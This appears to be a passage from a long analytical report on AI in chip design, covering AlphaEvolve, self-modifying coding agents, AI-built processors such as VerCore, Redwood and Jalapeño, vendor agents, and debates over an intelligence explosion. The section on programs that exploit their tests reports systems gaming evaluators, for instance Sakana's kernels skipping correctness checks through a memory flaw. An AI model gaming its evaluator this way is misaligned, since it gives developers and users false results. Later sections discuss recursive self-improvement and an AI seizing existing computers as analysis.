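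A second version of ArchAgent designed prefetchers for three levels of cache, a harder problem. Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent v2*, followed the rules of a 2026 design contest and used its separate test programs. After about two months of searching, their design was 3.8% faster than the contest's baseline and 0.3% faster than the winning human design. It beat the human design by about 2% on a single core with limited memory bandwidth but lost by about 1.5% on multiple cores. One simulation could take 12 hours or more, and multi-core simulations were so slow that the group used them only in the last stage of the search.

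The first stage of this search tested more than 12,000 candidates. The best design kept improving, but the average candidate did not. The largest single improvement, about 4%, came midway through, when AlphaEvolve combined three designs that had developed in separate groups. This supports keeping varied candidates in the database. Gonzalez and colleagues say the final design mostly combines known ideas and has limited novelty.

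### Programs that exploit their tests

Searches that use language models can exploit flaws in their evaluators, as Eurisko and some of Layzell's circuits did. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolution with language models to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. As Import AI (2025) reported, the company claimed that its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in its evaluator.

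Sakana admitted the problem in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers, and it could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark. Without a working check, a kernel can score well for speed by leaving out part of the calculation. Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and promised to revise its results. The claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times are therefore not reliable evidence of what the method can do.

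ArchAgent had a similar problem. One of its early policies seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%. The policy sent some data past the cache, which the simulator did not support, so the data disappeared and the simulated processor spent no time writing it to memory. The simulator had a check against this, but the compiler removed the check when the group built the simulator to run fast. The simulator only replays recorded memory requests and does not compute a program's results, so the lost data caused no wrong answer that would have revealed the error.

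One remedy is to limit what the search can change, as Google did with its scheduling rule and tile sizes. This isn't always possible. The 2026 prefetching contest limited how much storage a design could use, but the simulator could not measure it. In ArchAgent v2, the language model therefore wrote both the design and the function that reported its size. Gonzalez and colleagues used other language models to check samples of the code and checked the final design by hand.

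Mathematical proof is a stricter test. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) applied it to programs for quantum computers. Current quantum computers are too small to run these programs, and ordinary computers can't simulate them. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), teams of agents based on Gemini 4 had to prove every result in Lean, software that checks each step of a proof. Only ideas that passed could enter the teams' shared notebook.

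The agents reduced the resources needed for one calculation for fusion research by a factor of 11.8, using a measure that combines the amount of quantum memory with the number of operations. They reduced the resources needed to simulate a light-sensitive molecule by a factor of 8. A proof can't be fooled the way Sakana's test was, but people still have to state correctly what the program should do and how to count the resources it uses. The figures come from Google, which has published the proofs and problem statements so that others can check them. Even the improved programs will probably need more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will have.

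### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people use. Some researchers have instead built coding agents that edit themselves. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model instructions and tools for tasks such as editing files.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version wasn't possible until powerful language-model agents existed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes instead of proving that they help. An agent edits its own Python code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks.

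The system keeps an archive of agents, any of which can become the parent of a new one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the result as a growing tree, which lets the search explore several paths at once. A bad edit does less damage than it did in Eurisko, because the tests can expose it and the earlier agents remain in the archive.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure for deciding what an agent should improve, which its designers wrote specifically for programming benchmarks. *Hyperagents* (2026), its most direct successor, makes that procedure editable too. The experiments compare the full system with a version whose improvement procedure stays fixed, a version without the archive, and the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The first comparison is the most informative, because if the full system does better, it has improved its way of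 making improvements as well as its performance on the tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this approach with gains in more than one field.

Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agents to develop by evaluating their whole families of descendants, since an agent that scores well on programming tasks may still be poor at producing better agents.

These systems usually leave the language model unchanged. An agent can write itself a better file editor, but the same model controls how the agent uses it. The tests also stay fixed, so an agent gains no advantage in the search by improving at something they don't measure. A better surrounding program can help a model use more of its ability, but the gains will probably shrink as that ability becomes the limit.

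AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving the underlying model, because its faster kernel helps train new versions of Gemini. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, which could make AlphaEvolve better. In 2025 they described the gains from this feedback as moderate and said each round took months.

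## How much of a chip can AI design today?

AlphaEvolve and ArchAgent improved individual parts of chips, and engineers designed the rest. In 2026 three projects reported AI doing much more of the work. The start-up Verkor used AI agents to build a small processor core, and another start-up, Architect Labs, used AI to build an accelerator for robots and drones. OpenAI worked with Broadcom, which helps other companies design custom chips, on a data-centre accelerator called Jalapeño.

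| | VerCore (Verkor) | Redwood (Architect Labs) | Jalapeño (OpenAI and Broadcom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | A 219-word specification, manuals and a reference simulator | A high-level specification by two architects | The architecture and the main design decisions |
| What AI did | RTL, tests and layout | RTL, tests, proofs, firmware and kernels | Explored implementations, improved arithmetic circuits, helped with verification, wrote kernels |
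| Reported time | 12 hours | Under two weeks | Nine months to tape-out |
| Physical state when reported | Simulation only | Running on an FPGA | Working samples from a fab |

AI did the largest share of the work on the two designs that had not been to a fab.

### A processor from 219 words

Verkor's system, Design Conductor, runs language models as a group of agents that can execute commands, edit files and start other agents. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) print the specification they gave it. It called for a core that runs the basic 32-bit instructions of RISC-V, an open standard, plus multiplication. The core had to have five pipeline stages, to work on up to five instructions at once, and average no more than 1.5 clock ticks per instruction. The agents were to aim for a 1.6 GHz clock rate and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors.

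The agents wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote the RTL with a test for each module. They checked the whole core by running the same program on the simulated core and on Spike, an existing simulator of the RISC-V instruction set, and comparing the values each one stored. In one test, the core stored its third value in the wrong place. The agents traced the fault to a jump in the program. The core had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and executed it instead of discarding it. Once the core matched Spike on every test program, the agents took several versions to a layout and used the timing reports to revise the RTL.

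The best version had reached 1.48 GHz, a little below the target, when Verkor ended the run. Krishna and colleagues compare its CoreMark score of 3,261 with that of an old 1.2 GHz Intel Celeron. The reported area excludes the caches. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so a fab could not manufacture it without further work. Nobody had manufactured the core when Verkor announced it, as Kundu pointed out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Verkor planned to show an FPGA version at a conference in July 2026.

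The specification was short, but its wording mattered a lot. Without the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agents sometimes produced a core that was much slower at branches. They also made mistakes an experienced designer would avoid. They sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran in order, like an ordinary program's, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines would make the circuit faster. The timing reports exposed these errors, but this took extra computing. Krishna and colleagues expect that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

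Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V cores during training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious", but their next project is better evidence against it, because they knew of no existing hardware that did the same job. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model stores about text it has already processed. The agents worked for about 80 hours from a page of instructions, Google's papers and an existing software version. The design has 5,129 floating-point units and meets its 125 MHz target on an FPGA layout.

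The agents checked this accelerator in simulation, using data from a small language model. The simulation covered all 36 of the model's layers but only 64 tokens (pieces of text) of context, because Verkor didn't have enough servers for more. The checks found a bug in which a circuit approximated exponentials too crudely. Verification and meeting the timing target used the most computing, much as they take up most of a human team's effort. The main bottleneck was people reviewing the results.

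### Redwood's projected efficiency

According to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip* (2026), designing a custom chip takes roughly two years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Architect Labs wants to reduce both. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the company's AI generated everything below the architects' specification without human help, and that engineers could change the specification and have a new version checked and running on an FPGA in under 48 hours.

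Every block reached 95% coverage, meaning that its tests exercised that share of a list of targets, such as lines of RTL or particular situations. High coverage doesn't prove that the circuit is correct. The AI also wrote the tests, so if it misread the specification, it could have made the same mistake in the circuit and the tests. Running the design on an FPGA is a more independent check. The FPGA version runs Llama and Qwen language models with billions of parameters, which is good evidence that the basic design works.

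The efficiency claim is much weaker because it compares estimates for Redwood with measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. Buntz (2026) explains in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that the company measured the design on an FPGA at 250 MHz and used the results to model a chip made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process. The modelled chip had 1.75 times the throughput of the Jetson and used about 47% less power, which gives the claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt, allowing for rounding. If a real chip ran 20% slower than the model and used 50% more power, the advantage would fall to about 1.8 times.

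Redwood also handles a narrower range of work than the Jetson, which probably explains some of its advantage. In the same week, Nvidia announced a successor to the Jetson with twice the performance of the current version, due in the first half of 2027. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection", which seems fair.

Architect Labs says that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next Redwood. The company calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement, but the model could have done the same work on any computer able to run it.

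At least one small AI-assisted design has gone further and reached tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents and submitted a design for manufacture within five weeks. The design went on a community shuttle, a production run that many small designs share to spread the cost. The paper also reports a verification grade for each layer, from the application down to the chip.

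### How long Jalapeño took

Jalapeño is built for inference, which means running trained AI models. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom handled its physical implementation and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the time at about 16 months.

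The two figures have different starting points. SemiAnalysis counts from when hiring for the team began in mid-2024. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which reports on a talk by OpenAI's engineers, counts the nine months from the first RTL. Tape-out was in November 2025, so the RTL work must have begun around February 2025. The team already had an architecture by then, which the engineers dated to late 2024. The shorter figure therefore leaves out about seven months in which OpenAI recruited and decided what to build.

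Even 16 months is quick compared with the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give for a leading-edge chip, though they don't define the starting point either. OpenAI credits its models with exploring implementations and shortening each round of design, measurement and verification. The engineers could make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL.

Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and its very capable team. Broadcom's experience must have helped too. AI probably saved time, but no comparable team worked without it, so nobody can say how much.

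### What the circuit percentages measure

OpenAI compared some AI-assisted circuits with human baselines. Tom's Hardware lists improvements of 56% for a multiplier for 16-bit BF16 numbers, 21% for a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps a running total. The chip's matrix units became 10% smaller, and its SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, became 8% smaller.

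The last two figures are reductions in area, but it is unclear what the first three measure. Tom's Hardware and ServeTheHome both present them as gains in power, performance and area, without giving a formula. If the 56% is a fall in area alone, the multiplier is less than half its former size. If it is a fall in the product of power, delay and area, each could have fallen by only 24%, since 0.76³ is about 0.44. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI didn't specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind the area figures. They do report that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and used less power than the initial ones.

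The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. An initial block that engineers wrote quickly is easier to improve on than one they have refined for months, and OpenAI has not described how much work went into its baselines. The gains on larger units are smaller than the 56% for one multiplier, as expected, because a matrix unit also contains storage, wiring and other circuits.

### Why AI can't take all the credit for efficiency

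OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput. The test was InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the per-watt results by those ratings gives the throughput per chip in the last column.

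| Language model | Nvidia system | Tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño / Nvidia | Ratio | Tokens per second per chip, Jalapeño / Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9 | 59,800 / 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7 | 13,700 / 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5 | 12,700 / 16,600 |

On the two larger models, a Jalapeño chip did less work than an Nvidia chip, and Jalapeño's advantage came entirely from its lower power rating.

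Several human decisions help explain this efficiency. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory than the HBM3E in the Nvidia systems, and generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. TSMC makes Jalapeño in N3P, a more advanced process than the one Nvidia used for the GB200 and GB300. OpenAI's architects also gave each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory and built a separate fast network for the most common exchanges between cores. These design choices save time and energy because less data has to travel far.

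Shan and colleagues consider the comparison with those Nvidia systems partly unfair, and prefer to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's newer Rubin, which uses the same manufacturing process and generation of memory. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, and about as many per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, but Jalapeño's did not. The comparison with Rubin makes memory and manufacturing less likely explanations for Jalapeño's lead, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the architecture and how much from the AI-assisted circuits.

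The circuit gains alone would probably explain little of the reported 50% to 90% rise in work per watt. If the matrix and SIMD units drew half the chip's power and AI cut their power by 10%, work per watt would rise by about 5%.

OpenAI supplied all the figures, though Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in its laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips. The runs used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis prefers a newer test with long, multi-step conversations, which is closer to how people use AI agents, but had no such results for Jalapeño. A revised chip was already being manufactured and should do about 25% more work per watt.

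### Kernels written by AI

AI's contribution is easier to see in Jalapeño's software, because people and AI wrote code for the same hardware. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels by human experts. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI validated them on the chip. The figures cover only attention and the mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, so the whole model would speed up by less.

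These gains are much larger than the 23% that AlphaEvolve achieved on a kernel for training Gemini. One likely reason is that engineers had years of experience with Google's chips, while Jalapeño was new and its human-written kernels had not been optimized for long. Throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks of further work, which suggests that easy improvements remained.

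Developing kernels quickly may matter more than making any one kernel fast. OpenAI's team used Codex, its coding agent, to bring three models that weren't in the original production plan to high performance within two months. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. People guided much of the early work, but Codex later wrote the special attention kernels for DeepSeek R1 without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, according to Shan and colleagues. New chips often fail to attract users because too little software runs well on them, so faster kernel development could make custom chips worthwhile for more companies.

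### Agents from the big three software vendors

Most chip designers will get AI agents through the design software they already use. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market for that software, and all three now sell agents that write RTL and tests, run design tools, read the reports and decide what to try next. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts one research system of this kind from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from 2026 by the end of August.

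The vendors rely on their older tools, often called engines, to check what the agents produce. If an agent rewrites a netlist to make it smaller, an equivalence checker tries to prove that the new netlist gives the same outputs as the old one for every input. Other engines check the timing and the layout. If a check fails, the agent gets the report and tries again. The engines do not depend on the language model, so a wrong answer will usually fail the checks.

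Checks can still miss some errors. Liu and colleagues note that a correct netlist can cause failures later if it comes with outdated timing limits or the wrong version of a cell library. Simulation covers only the cases someone thought to test, and an equivalence checker will pass an accurate copy of a faulty design. People still have to decide whether the specification describes the chip they need. A Synopsys director told Tom's Hardware that people would continue to make the crucial approvals.

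Cadence and Synopsys both rate their agents from Level 1 to Level 5, but their scales measure different things, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). Cadence's scale runs from optimisation software, through chat and reasoning, to full autonomy from specification to verification with minimal human help. Synopsys's scale depends more on how many agents work together and how far they can adapt and make decisions. Cadence announced Level 5 in June, but one of its directors described this as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the technology at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys also claims Level 5 but insists that engineers must always stay involved. Siemens doesn't use levels. No outside body defines or tests the levels that Cadence and Synopsys use.

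The speedups are just as hard to compare.

| Source of the figure | Claimed improvement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times | One round of RTL validation, from five weeks to under a day |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times | Time to validated RTL, compared with its own tools without agents |
| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in some cases | Specification to verified RTL, compared with a team working four to six months |
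| Synopsys | 25% to 40% | Debugging time, in early evaluations |
| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL |
| Siemens | More than 10 times | Measuring the speed and power of library cells |

All of these figures come from the vendors or their customers, and many are best cases. They also depend on which task is measured. Synopsys's two largest figures, speedups of 50 times and 2 times, could both be true, because by Amdahl's law a 50-fold speedup of about half the work would make the whole job only about twice as fast. In that case, the smaller figure would be the better guide to a project's schedule.

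The claims are also weaker for physical design. A single run of a physical design tool can take days or weeks, and an agent has to wait for it just as an engineer would. Customers could settle some of these questions by testing the products side by side, if their licences let them publish the results.

### Tests outside the companies

Anyone can inspect academic benchmarks, but most of their circuits are small. *EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with evolutionary search and solved 98.1% of the problems in VerilogEval v2 and 92% of those in RTLLM v2, two standard tests of writing Verilog from a description. The same search raised a much smaller model to 92.3% on VerilogEval, so that test is now too easy to separate strong systems from weaker ones. Hsin and colleagues also found inconsistencies in its problem statements and reference solutions.

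They built a harder benchmark, IC-RTL, mainly from a Taiwanese national chip-design contest. A candidate that failed any test received a large penalty. Otherwise its score was

S = −(A × L) / η,

where A is its area, L is the time it takes and η is a scaling constant. Free software could calculate this more than 30 times as fast as commercial tools could, and the group then used commercial tools to confirm the gains. Its best circuit, for a form of data compression called Huffman coding, had a product of power, delay and area 66% lower than the contest entrant's. The average reduction across all the problems was 17%, so most of the gains were much smaller.

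This is better evidence than a speedup reported by a vendor, because the problems are public and the baseline is someone else's working design. But Hsin and colleagues tested their own system, and they compared it with designs by contest participants, who presumably had less time and experience than a commercial team.

*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) sets a task closer to an architect's job. Agents choose the design of an AI accelerator to run a fixed set of matrix multiplications as fast as possible. The die has a maximum area, and it also has a maximum perimeter because connections to memory take up space along its edge. The agents write and run their own search programs, then submit one design per turn to a separate evaluator. Because the evaluator scores each design again, an agent can't gain by misreporting its result, although it could still exploit a flaw in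 the evaluator.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, have founded Ricursive Intelligence to apply AI to chip design more broadly. Sequoia, which led the company's first funding round, published *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* within weeks of its founding. The achievement it cites is AlphaChip's use in four generations of Google's TPU. AlphaChip was used only for layout, and its advantage over other layout methods is still disputed.

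According to Sequoia, the founders' core belief is that chip design is the bottleneck for computing power. To remove that bottleneck, their company would have to speed up architecture and verification as well as layout. The belief may be wrong for the largest buyers of AI chips, since Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's main constraint is the supply of electricity to its data centres.

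## Why might automated design outpace human engineering?

In nearly all the work described so far, people chose the problem and a machine searched for a better answer. Some writers have gone further and predicted that machines will design better machines than people can, and much sooner. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

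The first part of this argument is true almost by definition, but the explosion doesn't follow from it. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might improve on the second by even less. The definition is also very demanding. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his remark that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people were more imaginative.

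Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the idea to engineering in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He used "automated engineering" to mean computers turning a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. He gave Eurisko as an early example and expected later systems to think about a million times as fast as a human brain.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about investment. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much extra ability a system gets back when it spends its ability on improving itself. Between them, these writers and the researchers who evolved circuits rely on five premises:

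1. Machines can work through the steps of a design faster than people.
2. Copying a capable designer costs little, so one can quickly become thousands.
3. Machines can keep every past design and test result, and use them all.
4. Machines can use designs that people avoid because they are too hard to understand.
5. Better designs can run the designer, so each improvement helps to find the next.

Each premise is partly true, but they don't all help at once, and the fourth can work against the first.

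### Speed, copying and memory

Automated design might outpace human engineering because processors can perform sequential steps much faster than brains can. A neuron fires about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 sequential steps. Yudkowsky calculates that a 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds would contain only about 10¹² remarks after 150,000 years. Sequential speed matters because many inventions depend on earlier ones, and hiring more people doesn't remove the wait. But a processor step is far simpler than a remark, so we can't use these numbers to work out how much faster a machine would design a chip.

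Thinking is also only part of the work. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their progress depends mainly on how fast the researchers think. Telescopes and particle accelerators run on full schedules, so doubling the speed of every astronomer would mostly lengthen the queues for telescopes. Chip design is limited partly by thinking speed and partly by tools, since an agent that writes RTL quickly still has to wait for the physical design tools.

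Yudkowsky replies that a machine held up by slow equipment would invest in faster equipment and meanwhile get more out of the data it already had. He concedes that building equipment takes much longer than rewriting a program.

Yudkowsky illustrates copying with a 1999 chess game in which more than 50,000 people voted on moves against Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that the players could share ideas only in words, whereas AI systems could have copied the best player's skill. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, and admits that this substantially weakens the example.

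Copying is still an advantage, since an engineer takes decades to train and a program takes minutes to duplicate. But copies share the same faults. If five independent reviewers each miss half the errors in a design, all five will miss a given error only about 3% of the time, whereas five copies of one language model might all miss the same half. Extra copies therefore help more when they try different candidates than when they check each other's work.

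Memory has better experimental support. AlphaEvolve did worse when each prompt contained the original program instead of AlphaEvolve's earlier successes, and AlphaChip's layouts improved as it trained on more circuits. People must spend years at school before they can add anything to a field, which Yudkowsky counts as duplicated work. But engineers also have a shared memory in cell libraries, papers and old designs. A machine can learn only from the records its owner holds, and records of the most advanced chips are usually private.

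### How testing limits the search

A search can't select a candidate until its evaluator has scored that candidate. Suppose a search needs 10,000 candidates. The table shows how long the testing takes with candidates tested one at a time, 100 at a time, and with a learned predictor, which is a program that estimates the scores of new candidates from earlier results. Here the predictor discards 99% of the candidates before the real test, and the table doesn't include the predictor's own running time.

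| Length of one test | One at a time | 100 at a time | 100 at a time, after the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | 1 second |
| 1 hour | 14 months | 4.2 days | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 27 years | 100 days | 1 day |

Proposing candidates a thousand times as fast would not shorten the time needed to test each one. This is why automated design has done well on adders and kernels, which a computer can score in seconds or minutes, but would struggle with anything that needs a finished chip for each test.

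Parallel testing can speed up a search only so much when each round of candidates depends on the results of the last. Thompson's search ran for about 5,000 generations. If each test had taken a day, the search would have taken nearly 14 years, even with a separate chip for every candidate in a generation.

Predictors can save far more time, but their errors become more damaging as the search grows, because the winner of a large search is often a candidate the predictor overrated. Suppose true quality and the predictor's errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. The best of 10,000 accurately tested candidates would be, on average, 3.85 standard deviations better than a typical one. The candidate with the best predicted score would be only 3.85/√2, or 2.7, standard deviations better. Accurately testing about 200 candidates would do as well. Running the slow test on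 the candidates with the best predicted scores recovers some of the loss, so the slow test remains necessary.

Simulation can also replace slow physical tests. Foresight Institute's *Automated engineering with genetic algorithms* describes how researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a genetic algorithm with computer models of diesel engines to sort through billions of combinations of settings, far more than anyone could have tested on real engines. The resulting designs reduced pollution and improved fuel efficiency. But the method works only as well as the model, and engineers had good models of diesel engines because they had spent decades measuring real ones.

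A better proposer needs fewer tests to find a good design. Natural selection proposes changes blindly, so it needs an enormous number of tests. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. He also calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (The usual approximation is 2 ln(N) / s generations, where N is the population and s is the advantage.) A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Human knowledge can therefore replace a vast number of blind trials, which helps explain why language models, which are trained on it, are useful proposers.

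Even a fast and accurate evaluator may measure the wrong thing. If it scores only speed and area, the search can select a chip that wears out in a year or leaks a user's passwords. Human engineers forget requirements too, but they often notice an absurd design when they see it. Adding all such requirements to the evaluator makes it slower, and someone still has to think of them.

### Designs that nobody understands

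The design rules that Thompson's tone detector broke also make circuits easier to test. Suppose a circuit has ten parts with ten internal states each. If the parts affect one another only through a few well-defined connections, engineers can test the 100 states part by part and then check the connections. If any part can affect any other, they have 10¹⁰ combinations to consider. A search that ignores the rules may find a smaller circuit, but that circuit may be so hard to test that the speed of automated design no longer helps.

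Repair is also harder. When a chip fails in a customer's computer, engineers need to work out which part caused the failure and what else a change would affect. They could rerun the search instead, but the evaluator would have to reproduce the failure, and working out how to do that is often most of the work. The new circuit might also differ from the old one throughout, so engineers would have to verify all of it again.

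An equivalence checker can prove mathematically that a circuit matches its specification, even if nobody understands how the circuit works. This lets automated tools use unfamiliar designs for parts whose function people can state exactly. It doesn't help when the hard problem is deciding what a part should do.

### When better designs run the designer

The fifth premise is the one that could let a fast designer cause an explosion in computing capability. Yudkowsky describes a simple version based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. Because each doubling would take half as long as the one before, the infinite series would take 36 months in total.

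Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen in this situation, but by 2013 he no longer thought Moore's law would matter much. He expected better algorithms to bring larger gains than faster chips, and he expected an AI to take over existing computers before a factory could make it new ones. His later argument is mainly about software, so anyone who uses it to predict rapid progress in chips also needs an argument about manufacturing.

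He compares three possible outcomes to a nuclear reactor, where growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If returns are low, self-improvement fizzles. For example, if improvement grows with the base-10 logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of effort bring 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 units to the effort raises total improvement only to 3.001. If each gain leads to a slightly larger one, growth is steady, as in the world economy. If each gain leads to a much larger one with little delay, growth is explosive.

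The speed of growth depends as much on the delay between rounds of improvement as on the return from each round. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With the same average, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not emerged late. The months each new chip spends in the fab would similarly slow a program that designs the chips it runs on.

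Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that each improvement in the brain was harder than the last. He admits that this is hard to quantify. It is also weak evidence about chips because, as he agrees, problems that were hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. AlphaEvolve's small speedup of Gemini's training shows that the feedback loop exists, but it isn't evidence of high returns.

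### Hanson and the case for many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson has been the most persistent critic of the idea that one machine could pull far ahead. He debated it with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and its system then improves very quickly.

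Hanson objects that innovation rarely works this way. Most new ideas are tiny compared with the world economy, and progress comes from accumulating many of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most of the value in tools lies in specific tools, and that we shouldn't expect intelligence to be different. A better cache policy, for example, doesn't help solve a wiring problem.

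Earlier chip design tools, from placement software to logic synthesis, did not cause a sudden jump in computing capability. New methods also spread. Researchers outside Google soon built an open-source system that matched some of AlphaEvolve's results, and the three biggest vendors of chip design software sell AI agents to competing chip companies.

Yudkowsky has two replies. First, everyone who used those earlier tools had the same kind of brain and could improve only the tools, so he thinks the past is a poor guide to machines that can also improve the mind that designs them. Second, catching up depends on being able to copy improvements. China can grow faster than Australia by importing existing knowledge, but chimpanzees could not import human genes, and they fell further and further behind. If AI projects were too different to use each other's improvements, the leader might keep pulling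 ahead as humans did.

So far, knowledge about automated design has spread between companies more like it does between countries. Yudkowsky noticed that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code, and said in 2013 that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him partway towards Hanson's view. The first reply is harder to dismiss, because past tools always left the slowest steps to people, and nobody has seen what happens when tools do those steps too.

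Hanson hasn't changed his basic position. In *Foom update* (2022), he argued that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a powerful tool before thinking about how to control it. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he listed three kinds of advance that are each rare and that the local explosion needs together: very large single steps, techniques that improve abilities broadly, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long.

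Hanson also thinks growth could become much faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone more worried than he is, quotes his forecast that within a few centuries the world economy may begin doubling every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether the gains would come from one project or from the whole economy.

### Complexity and surroundings

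Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), which they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further advance takes more work. Allen and Greaves doubted that faster computers could overcome this, because software for human-level intelligence would first require a deep understanding of how people think.

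That last step now looks doubtful. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, and engineers have trained very capable language models without a full theory of how they work. The brake itself is easier to defend in chip design, where Siemens EDA's survey found that first samples now succeed less often despite better tools. More ambitious designs are one plausible cause. A machine might handle complexity better than people do, but it could also create more of it. Allen died in 2018, before language models could write useful hardware code.

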